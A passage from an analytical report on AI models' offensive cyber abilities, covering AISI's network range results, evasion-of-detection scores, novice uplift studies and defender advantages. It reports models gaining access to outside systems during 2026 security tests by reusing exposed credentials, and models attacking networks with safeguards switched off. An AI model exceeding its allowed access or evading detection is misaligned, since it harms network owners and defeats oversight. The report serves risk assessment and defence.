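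| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% on this range. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news reports compare the time it took to pass the test with the five months it took to build it.

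The range was new and had no intended solution, so published solutions cannot explain the result, though they might explain results on many of the Lyptus tasks. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 37 times the main Lyptus budget of two million, so a test with that cap would have missed this ability.

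Zero Energy still differs from a real target in several ways. Zorz and Thesis9 list these conditions, among others:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was watching or responding.
- One of the operating system's built-in protections was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
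- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

Because of the last of these, AISI treats the result as representing an attack by someone who already has a foothold. The next version will test breaking into a network separately from moving around inside it. The network's small size could have helped or hindered the models, since a larger network has more ways in but takes longer to explore.

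Other conditions held the models back, including the lack of internet access and human help. Better supporting software or bigger budgets might also have improved their results. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for networks like this one, but the models could do worse against a monitored company.

A time horizon cannot show that a model has reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity that OpenAI set for its own models, because the definition does not mention how long tasks take humans. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and AISI says its results support the rating.

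On the day of AISI's announcement, the NCSC published Peter Haigh's post about a "major step change". Haigh argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice to IT teams as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

The scores fit the description "step change". GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every run, and both later models passed every completed run. But a test that a model either passes or fails can make steady improvement look like a jump. AISI thinks that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and it cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Neither Zorz nor Thesis9 gives a human time for the range, so the result cannot go on the same chart as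 the Lyptus horizons.

### Staying unnoticed

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more cautious about one of the same models. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets had defences that Zero Energy lacked.

Irregular also scores separate skills. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% in network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. It scored 52% in avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 53% for GPT-5.3 Codex in an earlier Irregular evaluation. Irregular may have changed the tasks between evaluations, so these three scores may not be strictly comparable, but they show no sign that evasion has improved along with the other skills. The Lyptus tasks hardly test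 evasion, so the 5.7-month doubling time should not be applied to it.

### How much skill the attacker needs

A time horizon also doesn't measure anything about the person giving the instructions. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares two experiments that RAND, an American research organisation, ran on the same CTFs.

In the first experiment, novices and more technical users, some with a background in security, had eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder tasks. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the tasks to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each task in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers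 intervened only when a process froze.

Better models alone probably do not explain the difference. On the recent Lyptus trend, the time horizon doubles about once between August 2025 and the release of Opus 4.6, which would raise a 5% success rate to only about 9% on a success curve with a slope of 0.6. It probably mattered more that the AI could now run commands and correct its own mistakes, while a chatbot had to explain each step to someone who might not understand it. A trend in time horizons would not have predicted that change, because the models in such studies already work without a person in between.

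The researchers ran the agent themselves, so its usefulness to novices is an inference, but a reasonable one because they contributed so little to its work. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on another model's earlier work on the target. The test therefore looks somewhat easier than it should have been, but Sperisen and colleagues point out that real attackers could benefit in the same way from systems that their owners had only partly repaired.

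The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 involved much more capable people. According to Peters's summary, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from reconnaissance to stealing data. That estimate doesn't measure how much of the work succeeded.

According to the recent Lyptus trend, the best models at the time had a horizon of a little over two hours. Attackers can evidently use a model that cannot run a whole operation. They can divide the work into short tasks, check the results and make the remaining decisions themselves.

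Models have also gained access to outside systems with no attacker involved. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did this during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

### What defenders gain

Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests like theirs, which measure only attack, leave out what the same models do for defenders. This objection applies equally to the Lyptus study. If defenders improve as fast as attackers, a rising time horizon does not necessarily mean more successful attacks.

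AI also helps defenders. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, the NCSC's director of operations, Paul Chichester, said the British government was finding vulnerabilities that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

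Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the developer has written a repair and they have installed it. Attackers can also use the repair to locate the flaw. Suppose a company installs updates P days after their release, and attackers need E days after release to build an exploit. If E is smaller than P, the company is exposed for P − E days. With P = 30 and E = 20, that is ten days. If AI cuts E to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days, and the company would have to install updates within 11 days to get back to ten. It would also have more updates to install, because AI finds more flaws.

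Attackers may already be close to that speed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's HuggingFace breach heralds an unprecedented age of AI cyber warfare* reports that very few vulnerabilities go a week before someone exploits them. This is plausible for the vulnerabilities that attackers choose to use, but it can hardly be true of all disclosed vulnerabilities, since many are never exploited.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks would probably grow as a result. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) suggests that defenders may be held back because their work has to be reliable and involves more bureaucracy. A defending agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records system does serious harm, while an attacking agent that fails can often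 try another target.

Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose their target and timing and need to succeed only once, while defenders shape and observe their own networks, and an attacker has to get past every layer of protection. Lohn considered how AI might change each argument and concluded in April 2025 that there was no single answer to which side it would help. The models in these tests did not exist then, but none of the later results shows which side AI helps more overall.

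A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, suggests that if both sides have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will come from areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, physical systems and insiders.

Martin reported that, as of September 2026, software makers had issued updates at record rates for months with no comparable rise in attacks. This counts against the simplest prediction from a short doubling time, that attacks will grow as fast as AI hacking ability. But the same pattern would appear if attackers were slower than software makers to adopt the new models, or if many intrusions were not yet known.

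### Planning with a doubling time

A security planner can use the doubling time to judge how quickly plans and tests go out of date. The table shows how much the best models' horizon grows while someone carries out a decision:

| Time to carry out the decision | Growth if the horizon doubles every 5.7 months | Growth if it doubles every 9.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
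| 18 months | 8.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 36 months | 80-fold | 13-fold |

AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. Even if the slower trend is right, a company starting a three-year security programme should plan for attackers with far better tools than those available at the start. A government that relies on developers to restrict access should expect open-weight models with similar skills four to seven months later. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that users can easily bypass those models' safeguards.

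The planner can't use the trend to date the first successful attack on a particular network, because attackers need not wait until a model has a 50% chance of success. If a team of professional testers takes 40 hours to break in, an attacker using a model could succeed before the horizon reaches 40 hours. On a success curve with a slope of 0.6, a model with a 3.2-hour horizon would already complete about 10% of 40-hour tasks, so someone who tried it on 30 such networks would expect to get into three. That calculation extends the curve far beyond the study's tasks and ignores detection, so the true number could be as low as zero. It could also be higher if the attacker had a human helper or a larger token budget.

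The trend also doesn't forecast the number of attacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals. To know whether attacks are rising, policymakers have to count them. A more useful test of the risk to a defended network would have a human or AI security team defend against the model and record how often the team stops it.

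Much of the practical advice is the same whether the horizon doubles every four months or every ten. In *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, New Zealand's NCSC tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in, to watch for unusual behaviour on their networks and to have a plan for responding. It also recommends listing the systems that anyone can reach from the internet, then reducing their number.
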